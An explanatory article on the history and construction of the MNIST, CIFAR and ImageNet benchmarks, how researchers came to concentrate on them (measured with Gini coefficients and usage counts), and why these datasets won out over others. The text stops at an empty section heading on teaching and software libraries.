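# MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the standard benchmarks of deep learning: how they came to dominate and what that means for evaluation

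## The four datasets and what a benchmark is

MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and compare programs for image classification, the task of naming what a picture shows. MNIST holds handwritten digits. The two CIFAR sets hold thumbnail photographs of subjects such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet holds ordinary-sized photographs from the web, sorted under thousands of nouns. All four appeared between 1994 and 2009, and researchers came to use them routinely to test new ideas in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers.

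A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A greyscale MNIST digit, 28 pixels on a side, takes 784 numbers, and a CIFAR photograph, 32 pixels on a side in red, green and blue, takes 3,072. A classifier is a function that turns such a list into one label from a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits in MNIST. The function is learned from examples rather than written by hand. For a neural network, a learning algorithm starts from random settings and adjusts them until the network's outputs mostly match the labels of the examples in the training set.

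Good answers on the training set prove very little, because a program that merely stored every example would get them all right. So researchers hold back a second batch of labelled images, the test set, and use it only for scoring. The error rate is the share of test images that the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the rest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what such scores can support, write the error as an average:

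$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ the test set, $x_i$ an image and $y_i$ its label. For plain classification, $\ell$ is 0 when the model's prediction matches the label and 1 otherwise.

The test error estimates the error the model would make on fresh images from the same source, which is usually what people want to know. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if the test data are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and if there are enough of them. On the last condition, *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a reconstruction of how MNIST came about, gives the standard margin. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 images means 1% plus or minus 0.2 points, at 95% confidence. Strictly, that holds only if the test set has been used once, and researchers have reused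 MNIST's for about thirty years.

### The four parts of a benchmark

A dataset becomes a benchmark when people compare scores on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka count four parts of a benchmark, and MNIST has all of them. The task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The dataset has a fixed split of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The score is accuracy on the test images.

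The fourth part is a public comparison of different methods' scores. For MNIST this was at first a table on the personal website of Yann LeCun, who helped make the dataset. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, reprints the table as of February 2, 1999. A linear classifier, one of the simplest methods, got 12.0% of the test digits wrong. A nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new digit the label of the most similar stored digits, got 5.0% wrong. LeNet-5, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), got 0.8% wrong when its training set also included distorted copies of the digits. The best entry, a combination of several such networks, got 0.7% wrong.

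Accuracy has since reached 99.87%, or 13 errors in 10,000 digits. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) credits this result to Byerly and colleagues (2021).

### Where shared test sets came from

Researchers shared test data before any of these datasets existed. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of the principles of this practice to Bill Highleyman, who worked on machine recognition of handwritten characters around 1959 and mailed his data to other researchers. They also date his doctoral thesis to 1959, but the *‘Highleyman’s AI’ directory*, an online collection of documents about the episode, dates it to 1961. The directory also lists a 1968 paper by Munson and colleagues, "Experiments With Highleyman's Data", so researchers were still using the characters most of a decade later.

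The practice became established in the late 1980s through DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence after its results fell short of what had been promised. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, Charles Wayne, who managed a DARPA speech recognition programme that began in 1986, proposed stricter evaluation in response. He enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, to produce shared speech datasets, and he judged the funded teams by their scores on them. One early dataset, TIMIT, first came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contained ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into training and test sets.

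This arrangement of public training data, unseen test data and a single score is now called the Common Task Framework. It changed how people worked as well as how they got funded. The computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour".

### The datasets in numbers

Later accounts disagree about several of the dates and counts, so the table follows the dataset creators' own descriptions wherever they exist. It has two columns for ImageNet because the name refers to both a database of 14 million images and a much smaller 1,000-class subset used in a yearly contest. Results reported "on ImageNet" nearly always refer to the 2012 version of the contest subset, which can be called ImageNet-1k to avoid ambiguity.

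| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | Full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1994 | 2009 | 2009 | 2012 (first contest 2010) | 2009 (counts from August 2014) |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 | 14,197,122 in all, no official split |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000, plus 50,000 for validation | none set apart |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 21,841 |
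| Images per class (training / test) | about 6,000 / about 1,000 | 5,000 / 1,000 | 500 / 100 | 732 to 1,300 / 100 | 650 on average |
| Pixel size | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | 32 × 32, colour | varies | varies; about 400 × 350 on average in 2009 |
| Source of images | NIST handwriting samples | 80 Million Tiny Images, from web image search | 80 Million Tiny Images, from web image search | Flickr and web image search | Flickr and web image search |
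| Who labelled them | NIST | paid students | paid students | Mechanical Turk workers | Mechanical Turk workers |

CIFAR-100 is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has a tenth as many examples per class. The ImageNet-1k training set is about 25 times the size of either CIFAR training set and about 9% the size of the full ImageNet database.

### MNIST: digits from clerks and schoolchildren

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms, and it asked NIST to test how well existing systems could do it. NIST collected handwriting samples and split them into single characters. It still distributes the complete collection as Special Database 19, which contains 810,000 labelled character images from 3,600 writers.

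In the first releases, about 2,000 Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and 500 high-school students had written the test digits. The students' writing was much harder to read. Systems with error rates below 1% on the employees' digits had error rates of around 10% on the students'. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on a distribution shift. It made methods harder to compare, because a poor score could come from a weak method or just from the change of writers.

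Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and LeCun removed the mismatch by mixing the two groups, using a procedure that Yadav and Bottou reprint. The makers put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, so no student's writing appears in both. This gave nearly 30,000 images in each set, and they added digits from the Census employees to bring each to 60,000. The originals were black-and-white images of 128 × 128 pixels. The makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels, which introduced shades of grey, and placed its centre of gravity in the middle of a 28 × 28 frame.

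Finally they cut the test set from 60,000 images to 10,000. Yadav and Bottou suspect that the full set was too slow to process on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 digits were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them in 2019, which made it possible to test whether results on the official 10,000 still held for new digits after years of reuse. They also found that the first 5,001 images in the official test set come from high-school students and the remaining 4,999 from only 48 Census employees. The employees' writing is so clean that most classification errors come from the students' half.

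Bottou remembers that MNIST was already finished when he joined the work in the summer of 1994. Many accounts date the dataset to 1998, the year of the paper by LeCun and colleagues that made it famous.

Mixing the writers made MNIST a fairer way to rank methods, because training and test digits now came from much the same source. But it also meant that MNIST scores don't measure how well a system reads digits written by people unlike those it learned from, which NIST's original pair of sets had measured, though crudely.

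### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a summer school's labelling

The CIFAR photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman gathered by typing English nouns into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 × 32 pixels. Each picture's only label was the noun used to find it, and search engines of that period were often wrong. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) estimated that between 10 and 25% of the images under a given word were clean, so the labels were too noisy for scoring a classifier.

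In 2008 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair decided to have people label part of the collection properly. Students did the labelling that August at a summer school run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), after which the datasets are named. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024) give this account in *How Small is Big Enough?*, based on an interview with Fergus, who helped Krizhevsky write the labelling software and recalled the students going through the pictures together.

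Each student received one class, such as "ship", and looked through every image found by searching for that term or for narrower ones such as "frigate" and "ocean liner", removing those that didn't belong. An image could stay if the class name was a likely answer to the question of what was in the picture, if it looked like a photograph and not a line drawing, and if it showed one prominent object of the class. The object could be partly hidden or seen from an odd angle as long as a person could still identify it. The students earned an hourly wage, so they gained nothing by rushing, and Krizhevsky's team checked every label afterwards. The team also removed duplicates by comparing images pixel by pixel, with a tolerance loose enough to catch copies that someone had re-saved in a compressed format.

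According to Krizhevsky's download page, CIFAR-10 has ten classes that don't overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It leaves out pickup trucks because they count as neither automobiles nor trucks. The test set has 1,000 randomly chosen images from each class. CIFAR-100 followed the same procedure with 100 other classes, including pickup truck, in 20 groups of five. The groups are meant to make the task harder, since a crocodile is harder to tell from a lizard than from a truck. Some of the groupings are loose, and Krizhevsky admits on the page that mushrooms aren't really fruit or vegetables.

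CIFAR-100 has 20 broad categories and shares no class with CIFAR-10. Fergus remembered it differently, recalling that Hinton chose ten broad categories whose subcategories then became CIFAR-100. He was speaking fourteen years after the event, so the datasets themselves are a better source for these details.

The parent collection's creators withdrew it in 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. The two CIFAR sets, with their own hand-checked labels, stayed in use.

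### ImageNet and the contest drawn from it

ImageNet began with a dictionary. WordNet is a database of English that groups words of the same meaning into synonym sets, or synsets ("car" and "automobile" share one), and arranges these in a tree, with "chair" below "furniture". It has around 80,000 synsets for nouns. Deng and colleagues set out to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. Their 2009 paper describes a first release of 3.2 million images under 5,247 synsets and announces a plan to reach about 50 million within two years. The project never got there. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the count for August 2014 as 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets. (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put the autumn 2011 release at about 32,000 categories, which is hard to square with that figure.)

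A search engine would return at most about a thousand pictures for one query, so the team gathered more candidate images by searching for every synonym and adding words from higher up the tree. For example, they searched for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet". They also repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

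To find the good ones, Deng and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for small payments. Workers saw a batch of candidate images with a definition of the synset and marked those that contained the object. Some workers were careless and others honestly disagreed, so several people voted on each image. The number of votes needed depended on the category. For each synset, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of images, and the team used those votes to calculate how likely an image was to show the object, given its tally. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the confidence passed a set threshold. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that about 49,000 workers in 167 countries took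 part over several years.

An independent group checked a sample of synsets and found 99.7% of the images correctly labeled. Russakovsky and colleagues later examined 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five errors, the same rate. These checks show only whether the picture contains the thing the label names. Whether the label is the best or only name for the picture also turned out to matter, and they didn't test that.

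The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest, ran from 2010 to 2017. For the first edition, the organisers drew 1,000 synsets at random and removed the obscure ones. They replaced 321 in 2011, when they added a task that involved locating the object, which was difficult for categories like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test whether programs could distinguish classes that look very similar. The list has stayed the same since. It includes 120 breeds by the organisers' count (118 according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan). No class sits above another in the WordNet tree, so the list can't include both "dog" and a particular breed.

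ImageNet-1k is not strictly a subset of ImageNet. Its 1.28 million training images come from the database, but the organisers collected 150,000 new images for validation and testing, by the same method, so that no entrant could already have the labels.

Scoring raised a problem that MNIST doesn't have. Each contest image carries a single label, since marking every object in over a million photographs would have cost too much. Suppose the label is "strawberry" and the picture also shows an apple. A program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore let a program name up to five classes per image and counted it right if any of them matched:

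$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if the program's $j$-th guess for image $i$ matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. One match among the five guesses makes the minimum 0. The formula gives the top-5 error. Top-1 error counts only the program's most confident guess and corresponds to the ordinary error rate on MNIST and CIFAR. Top-5 and top-1 accuracy are 1 minus the corresponding errors. Top-5 is the more lenient measure. Because the list of labels includes so many dog breeds, a program that can recognize a terrier but can't tell which kind can still be counted as correct.

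The organisers tried a third measure that penalised mistaking one dog breed for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used only the top-5 measure.

The organisers withheld the labels of the test images, except in 2010, when they published them after the contest. Entrants submitted their program's answers, and a server scored them. Everyone did get the labels of the 50,000 validation images, which were meant for choosing between versions of a model before the final test. MNIST and the CIFAR sets come without a separate validation set. Outside the contest, researchers found it simplest to report their scores on ImageNet's validation images, so the ImageNet "test" result in most papers is a validation result.

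## How concentrated research is on these datasets

In June 2021, Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine learning papers with their datasets and scores, listed 4,384 datasets. Concentration is the degree to which a field's papers use only a few of the available datasets. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure concentration. It ranges from 0, when papers use all datasets equally often, to 1, when they all use the same one.

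### The Gini coefficient

Let $x_i$ be the number of times papers used dataset $i$, out of $n$ datasets. Then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j}$$

The numerator adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. The denominator scales the result so that it can't exceed 1.

Suppose a field's papers used five datasets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times. The most used dataset differs from the other four by 40, 50, 55 and 55, for a total of 200. The second differs from the three below it by 10, 15 and 15, for a total of 40. The third differs from each of the last two by 5, and the last two are equal. These differences add up to 250, or 500 when each pair is counted in both orders. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000, so the Gini is 0.50.

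The formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets. If one dataset out of five had all 100 uses, the formula would give 0.8 instead of 1. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$, here 5/4, corrects this and raises the Gini in the earlier example to 0.625.

The Gini can also be shown on a graph, as Cohen and Marcireau (2026) do in *LAND*, a review of datasets for brain-inspired sensors. The graph orders the datasets from least to most used and plots their running share of all uses. The plot is a straight diagonal if every dataset is used equally and sags below it otherwise. The (uncorrected) Gini is the area between the plot and the diagonal, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. In the example, the four least-used datasets out of five have only 40% of the uses.

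### Concentration within tasks

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) made the first measurement across the whole field. Its data came from Papers With Code, a site created by researchers at Facebook. Anyone could add a task, dataset or result, and software then searched for other papers that mentioned the same dataset. Koch and colleagues sorted the papers by task, such as image generation or face recognition, and treated the people working on each task as a community. After cleaning the data, they had 133 communities and 26,691 papers, which used 2,063 datasets a total of 49,008 times. They calculated the corrected Gini for each community in each year from 2015 to 2020.

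By 2020 the median Gini was 0.60. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite World Bank figures for income that run from about 0.25 in Slovenia, the most equal country, through 0.41 in the United States to 0.63 in South Africa, the least equal. Their regression also predicted that a community's Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. It controlled for size, age and lasting differences between tasks, since the Gini can change just because a community grows or gets older. A measure of evenness based on entropy gave the same trend.

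Every task community could have a high Gini but favour different datasets, so Koch and colleagues also looked at where the datasets came from. In half of the computer vision communities, at least 71.9% of dataset uses involved datasets made for another task. ImageNet, for instance, was made for recognising and locating objects, but researchers also use it to test programs that generate images. Only 7.49% of the papers on image generation used a dataset made for that task.

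In the median vision community, 53.3% of the distinct datasets in use had been made for that community's own task. Researchers kept making new datasets, but most papers used ones borrowed from other tasks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, likewise notes that new benchmarks often struggle to gain adoption against well-cited ones.

Language research borrowed datasets less often. Half of its communities borrowed less than 27.4% of the time, and 76.0% of the datasets in the median community were made for its own task. Concentration also rose more slowly in language research, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when Koch and colleagues included smaller tasks. They couldn't determine why language research differed. Its communities are larger, which may make them more self-sufficient, and text may be easier to collect and label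 than images.

The 71.9% borrowing figure includes cases where researchers added new labels to old images to suit a new task rather than using a dataset unchanged, so it is not a rate of misuse.

Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses, when each dataset is credited to the institution of its paper's last author. In a looser count, which included uses that the main analysis had dropped as unreliable, nine institutions accounted for more than half: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Princeton is on the list at least partly because of ImageNet, and AT&T because of MNIST. In the same looser count, the Gini coefficient across all datasets, regardless of task, rose from 0.31 in 2011 to 0.86 in 2020.

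Koch and colleagues tested how complete Papers With Code is by checking it against 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences. The site included 58.9% of them, but those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly rarely cited. Coverage was lower for older papers, at 38.9% for 2015 compared with 68.8% for 2020, but the included papers accounted for at least 86% of citations in every year.

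That check doesn't show whether the site recorded all the datasets each paper used, and there are signs that it didn't. Koch and colleagues list CIFAR-10 among the most widely used datasets on the site, but it isn't one of the eight they name as having more than 500 uses in a conservative count. The University of Toronto, where the CIFAR datasets come from, is also missing from the list of nine institutions. Gaps in the site's labelling seem the most likely explanation. The general trend probably holds despite such errors because it rests on 133 tasks, but the figures for any single dataset are much less reliable.

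### Shares of the individual datasets

Souza and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for 358 image datasets and their name variants. They found 37,242 papers that mention at least one in the title, abstract or keywords. Of the 264 datasets mentioned, four account for 62.71% of the papers: ImageNet, MNIST, COCO and CIFAR-10. COCO is a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, used mainly for finding and outlining objects. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet together account for 33.23%, and the top fifteen datasets for 81.67%.

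The total behind the 62.71% figure excludes papers that name none of the listed datasets, so the figure is not a share of all deep learning papers, or even of all computer vision papers. Souza and colleagues also built the list around CIFAR-10, including only datasets that share at least one task with it. Both choices make the share of the leading datasets look larger than it would in computer vision as a whole.

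Searching titles, abstracts and keywords also misses some papers that use a dataset, because authors often don't name every dataset there. Souza and colleagues acknowledge this and tried counting citations of the papers that introduced each dataset instead, but found that less precise and biased. A comparison with Papers With Code shows how uneven the gaps are. The site linked a paper to a dataset when the dataset's name appeared several times in the paper. Papers With Code 2, a community site built on the archived data, still displays the totals.

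| Dataset | Papers naming it in title, abstract or keywords, 2010–2022 (Souza and colleagues) | Papers in the archive (Papers With Code 2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,658 | 15,430 | 2.7 |
| MNIST | 5,647 | 7,651 | 1.4 |
| COCO | 4,894 | 11,922 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,366 | 16,145 | 3.7 |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 2,419 | 2,235 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,515 | 9,045 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 624 | 3,202 | 5.1 |
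| SVHN (house numbers) | 606 | 3,406 | 5.6 |

The left-hand counts come from a narrower set of 28,393 journal and conference papers with complete records. The two columns also cover different years and publications, so the differences between ratios matter more than whether any one ratio is above 1. The archive has six times as many papers for CIFAR-100 as the abstract search, but slightly fewer for the bird dataset. This is probably because papers about telling bird species apart name their dataset in the abstract, while CIFAR-100 tends to be the second or third dataset in a paper about something else, and the abstract doesn't mention it. MNIST's ratio may instead be low because the archive covers older papers poorly.

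Even the ranking of these datasets depends on how papers are counted. MNIST is well ahead of CIFAR-10 in the abstracts, but CIFAR-10 has more than twice as many papers in the archive. Any quoted ranking should therefore include the counting method.

Reading the papers themselves gives a better idea of how many datasets each one uses. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) surveys research on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries. Most of the papers it covers used either two or four datasets, whereas those in Souza and colleagues' sample name only 1.3 on average.

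### Comparison with two other fields

Research on satellite images has the opposite problem, with evaluations scattered across many benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 papers on general-purpose models for such images and found 401 benchmarks. The three most popular made up only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of the papers with usable data used none of the ten most popular. It concludes that nobody can rank these models from the published results.

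Yet the Gini for this scattered field is 0.51, not very far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found for the median task. The formula compares every dataset with every other, so a few benchmarks with dozens of uses and hundreds with one or two can produce a moderate value. The Gini measures only how unequal use is, so checking whether most papers have any dataset in common requires a second number, such as the share of the top three or four datasets.

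Research on event cameras, sensors that record changes in brightness instead of whole frames, looks more like the rest of computer vision. Cohen and Marcireau catalogued 423 datasets, nearly all of them for such cameras, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year from the citations that existing datasets received. It reached 0.65 in 2025, the highest value so far. The median paper cited one dataset. Citations measure use only roughly, because people also cite datasets they have only read about, but the result suggests concentration can persist even when a field produces new datasets quickly.

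### Use since 2022

Meta, which owned Papers With Code, shut it down in July 2025. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by Codesota, a would-be successor. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves the data files. In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee launched a new site under the old name, but a week later it held only about 3,000 results, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026).

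The source of the best-known usage counts stops in mid-2025, and the new site doesn't continue the series. The archived totals are also a poor guide to current use because they are cumulative. CIFAR-10 has more than eight times as many papers in the archive as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for language models, but much of that gap exists because CIFAR-10 was released twelve years earlier.

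In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify the datasets used in more than 100,000 papers at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022. Their collection grew from 16,951 papers for that year to 25,538 for 2024, so ImageNet's share must have fallen by at least a third.

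Much of this comes from AI researchers working more on language models. Papers using GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, three tests for language models, have multiplied since 2023. But this may not be the whole explanation, because the three main computer vision conferences grew by 31% between 2022 and 2024 in the same collection, while the number of ImageNet papers didn't grow.

MNIST and the CIFAR sets have no comparable yearly series, but there is evidence that people still use them. *Impact of ML Optimization Tactics on Greener Pre-Trained ML Models* (2024) ranked image-classification datasets on Hugging Face by likes and downloads in early 2024, and ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10 ranked highest. In the survey of model stealing, CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset for the models under attack, with 38 papers, followed by MNIST with 21 and Fashion-MNIST with 18. CIFAR-100 had 8.

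ImageNet's share of AI research is therefore falling, and the shares of the three smaller datasets probably are too, because language models have drawn attention away from image classification as a whole. There is much less reason to think that researchers who still work on image classification have moved to other datasets.

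## Why these datasets and not others

Researchers could have settled on any of several hundred image datasets. The usual explanations for why they chose these four are a convenient size, a familiar format, free access with a fixed test set, the ImageNet contest, support in software libraries, use in teaching, and reviewers who expect familiar numbers. All are plausible, but most apply to several datasets. One way to test them is to look at datasets that had some of the same advantages but attracted fewer users.

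Most of the direct evidence is about CIFAR-10 and comes from Souza and colleagues, who combined interviews, a survey and an analysis of citations. In 2022 they interviewed seven people: the researchers LeCun, Fergus and Yoshua Bengio, two doctoral students in Turin, and two current or former managers at CIFAR, the institute that ran the summer school. They began with people they knew and followed up their recommendations, but could not interview Hinton, Nair or Krizhevsky. CIFAR funded the study, and one member of the research team is a fellow of the institute. The interviews are mostly recollections by people with some stake in the dataset, though other records support part of what they said.

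### A size that computers could handle

A neural network learns better from more examples, but more examples also make each experiment slower. CIFAR-10 was a workable compromise. At one byte per number, its 50,000 training images take up about 154 megabytes. The ImageNet-1k training set would take up around 540 gigabytes, 3,500 times as much, if its images had the 400 × 350 pixels that were average for ImageNet in 2009. (In practice people compress the images for storage and shrink them before training, but the gap is still very large.)

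Fergus told Souza and colleagues that anyone developing a new method has to "iterate experiments quickly", and that ImageNet is still a bit too big for that. Researchers could try an idea on CIFAR-10 first and, if it looked promising, move to a larger dataset.

The best-documented example is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Hsu (2025) recounts its origins in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history for the Computer History Museum. Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a program that trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It ran on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip made for video games that does many multiplications at once. In 2011 a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the program to use more than one GPU, then spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom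 at his parents' house.

Bengio recalled that work on CIFAR-10 had produced tricks for training deeper networks, which Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Fergus wasn't sure AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10. Nobody can check that, but the code's history shows that Krizhevsky started with CIFAR-10.

A dataset could also be too small. In 2003, Fei-Fei Li and others collected Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. According to Souza and colleagues, it and MNIST were the two main datasets for recognising objects before 2009. But most of its categories have only about 50 images, while each CIFAR-10 class has 6,000. Caltech-101 had a six-year head start and well-regarded creators (Li went on to lead the ImageNet project), yet it isn't among the four datasets that dominate the literature from 2010 to 2022, probably because 50 images per category were too few once people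 wanted to train large neural networks.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST take about as little compute as CIFAR-10 but are used in far fewer papers. ImageNet is used in nearly as many papers as CIFAR-10, even though it takes much more compute.

### Ten classes, as in MNIST

Bengio attributed CIFAR-10's success more specifically to its similarity to MNIST. His group had done well on MNIST but had no comparable dataset of natural images. CIFAR-10 provided one with the same number of classes and about the same number of images, so "we could use the same kind of architectures". CIFAR-10 has fewer training images than MNIST, and they are in colour, but the datasets were similar enough for researchers to carry over much of what they had learned on digits.

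CIFAR-100 matches CIFAR-10 in almost everything except the number of classes, so free access, computing requirements and careful labelling can't explain why far more papers use CIFAR-10. Bengio's explanation was that CIFAR-100 spreads the same amount of data over ten times as many classes, which makes accuracy "much worse".

CIFAR-10 may have become more widely used than CIFAR-100 because it has ten classes, like MNIST, and researchers already had networks and habits suited to MNIST. Or CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class may have been too few for the networks of 2009, in which case the resemblance to MNIST mattered less. The two datasets differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

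Either way, the advantage should have shrunk as networks improved. By the end of 2014 the best models made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than people do, while CIFAR-100 still had room for improvement in 2022, according to Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Researchers who wanted a harder test could easily have switched to CIFAR-100, but CIFAR-10 stayed ahead. Only 1,734 of the 28,393 papers in Souza and colleagues' citation analysis date from before 2015. Even if all of them had named CIFAR-10, more than 2,600 later papers would also have named it, compared with at most 1,515 for CIFAR-100. So something other than the difficulty of the task kept researchers on CIFAR-10 after 2014.

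### Free access and a fixed split

Souza and colleagues asked researchers why they had chosen CIFAR-10 over similar datasets. They emailed authors listed on 3,033 papers that mention CIFAR-10 and received 295 complete answers, a response rate of just under 10%. Around 90% of respondents rated availability as very or extremely important, and the same share said this of comparability, meaning the dataset's use as a common benchmark. Fewer said so of label quality (72%) or the number of images (66%).

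The survey included only people who had chosen CIFAR-10, so it can't show what people who chose another dataset were looking for. The oldest paper by any respondent dates from 2016, so the answers are better evidence of why people kept using CIFAR-10 than of why its first users adopted it.

Free access was necessary, but it was already common by the time CIFAR-10 appeared. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how a graduate student, David Aha, set up the UCI repository to share datasets over FTP, an early way of transferring files.

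A fixed split is a more distinctive advantage. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reports that research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, has popular datasets such as MovieLens but generally no agreed test split or measure. Different papers divide and score the same data differently, and in one example the ranking of the methods reversed when the measure changed. With CIFAR-10, an author can usually compare a new score with published ones without rerunning anyone else's program. But CIFAR-100 also has a fixed split, so this can't explain the difference between the two datasets.

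### The ImageNet contest and AlexNet

ImageNet was far too large for quick experiments, so its popularity needs another explanation. The obvious one is the yearly contest.

According to Hsu, the best systems in the ImageNet contest were improving only marginally after the first two years. Then AlexNet nearly halved the error rate. Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

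The choice of dataset probably helped make the result persuasive. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, had won four image recognition contests. It also used GPUs, but the contests involved smaller datasets, and Hsu writes that these wins did not change the field. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two networks differed in more than the data they were tested on. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson similarly recalls that a stigma around deep learning only began to lift after "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood".

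AlexNet also made ImageNet more important. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the shift to deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later identified AlexNet's result as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. Hinton was one of AlexNet's creators, but the view is widely shared. Anyone who wanted to improve on AlexNet now had a reason to report results on ImageNet. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a general pattern in which the benchmark used to evaluate a popular model can become a standard too, even if the benchmark's creators never intended that.

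Contests don't usually have this effect. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 little-used ones, drawn from language and vision datasets with first recorded results in 2018. Two of the popular datasets had started as part of a competition, and so had three of the little-used ones. Other features did go with popularity:

| | Popular datasets (20) | Little-used datasets (20) |
|---|---|---|
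| Part of a competition | 2 | 3 |
| Own public leaderboard | 7 | 0 |
| First or last author at a leading university or company | 10 | 4 |
| Kinds of task (median) | 2 | 1 |

This comparison was small and exploratory, and some of the associations could run the other way. For example, a popular dataset gives more people the chance to find a new task for it. The sample also can't show what would happen after a contest as prominent as ImageNet's. Even a famous contest doesn't always lead researchers to adopt its data. Dehghani and colleagues note that academic researchers have made little use of the data from the Netflix Prize, a well-known challenge in recommending films. ImageNet probably stood out less because of the contest itself than because of a dramatic result that other researchers wanted to build on.

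The number of papers naming MNIST and CIFAR-10 also rose sharply after 2012, though neither dataset was part of the ImageNet contest. AlexNet's success probably contributed by drawing in newcomers who needed manageable datasets to learn on.

### Teaching and software libraries

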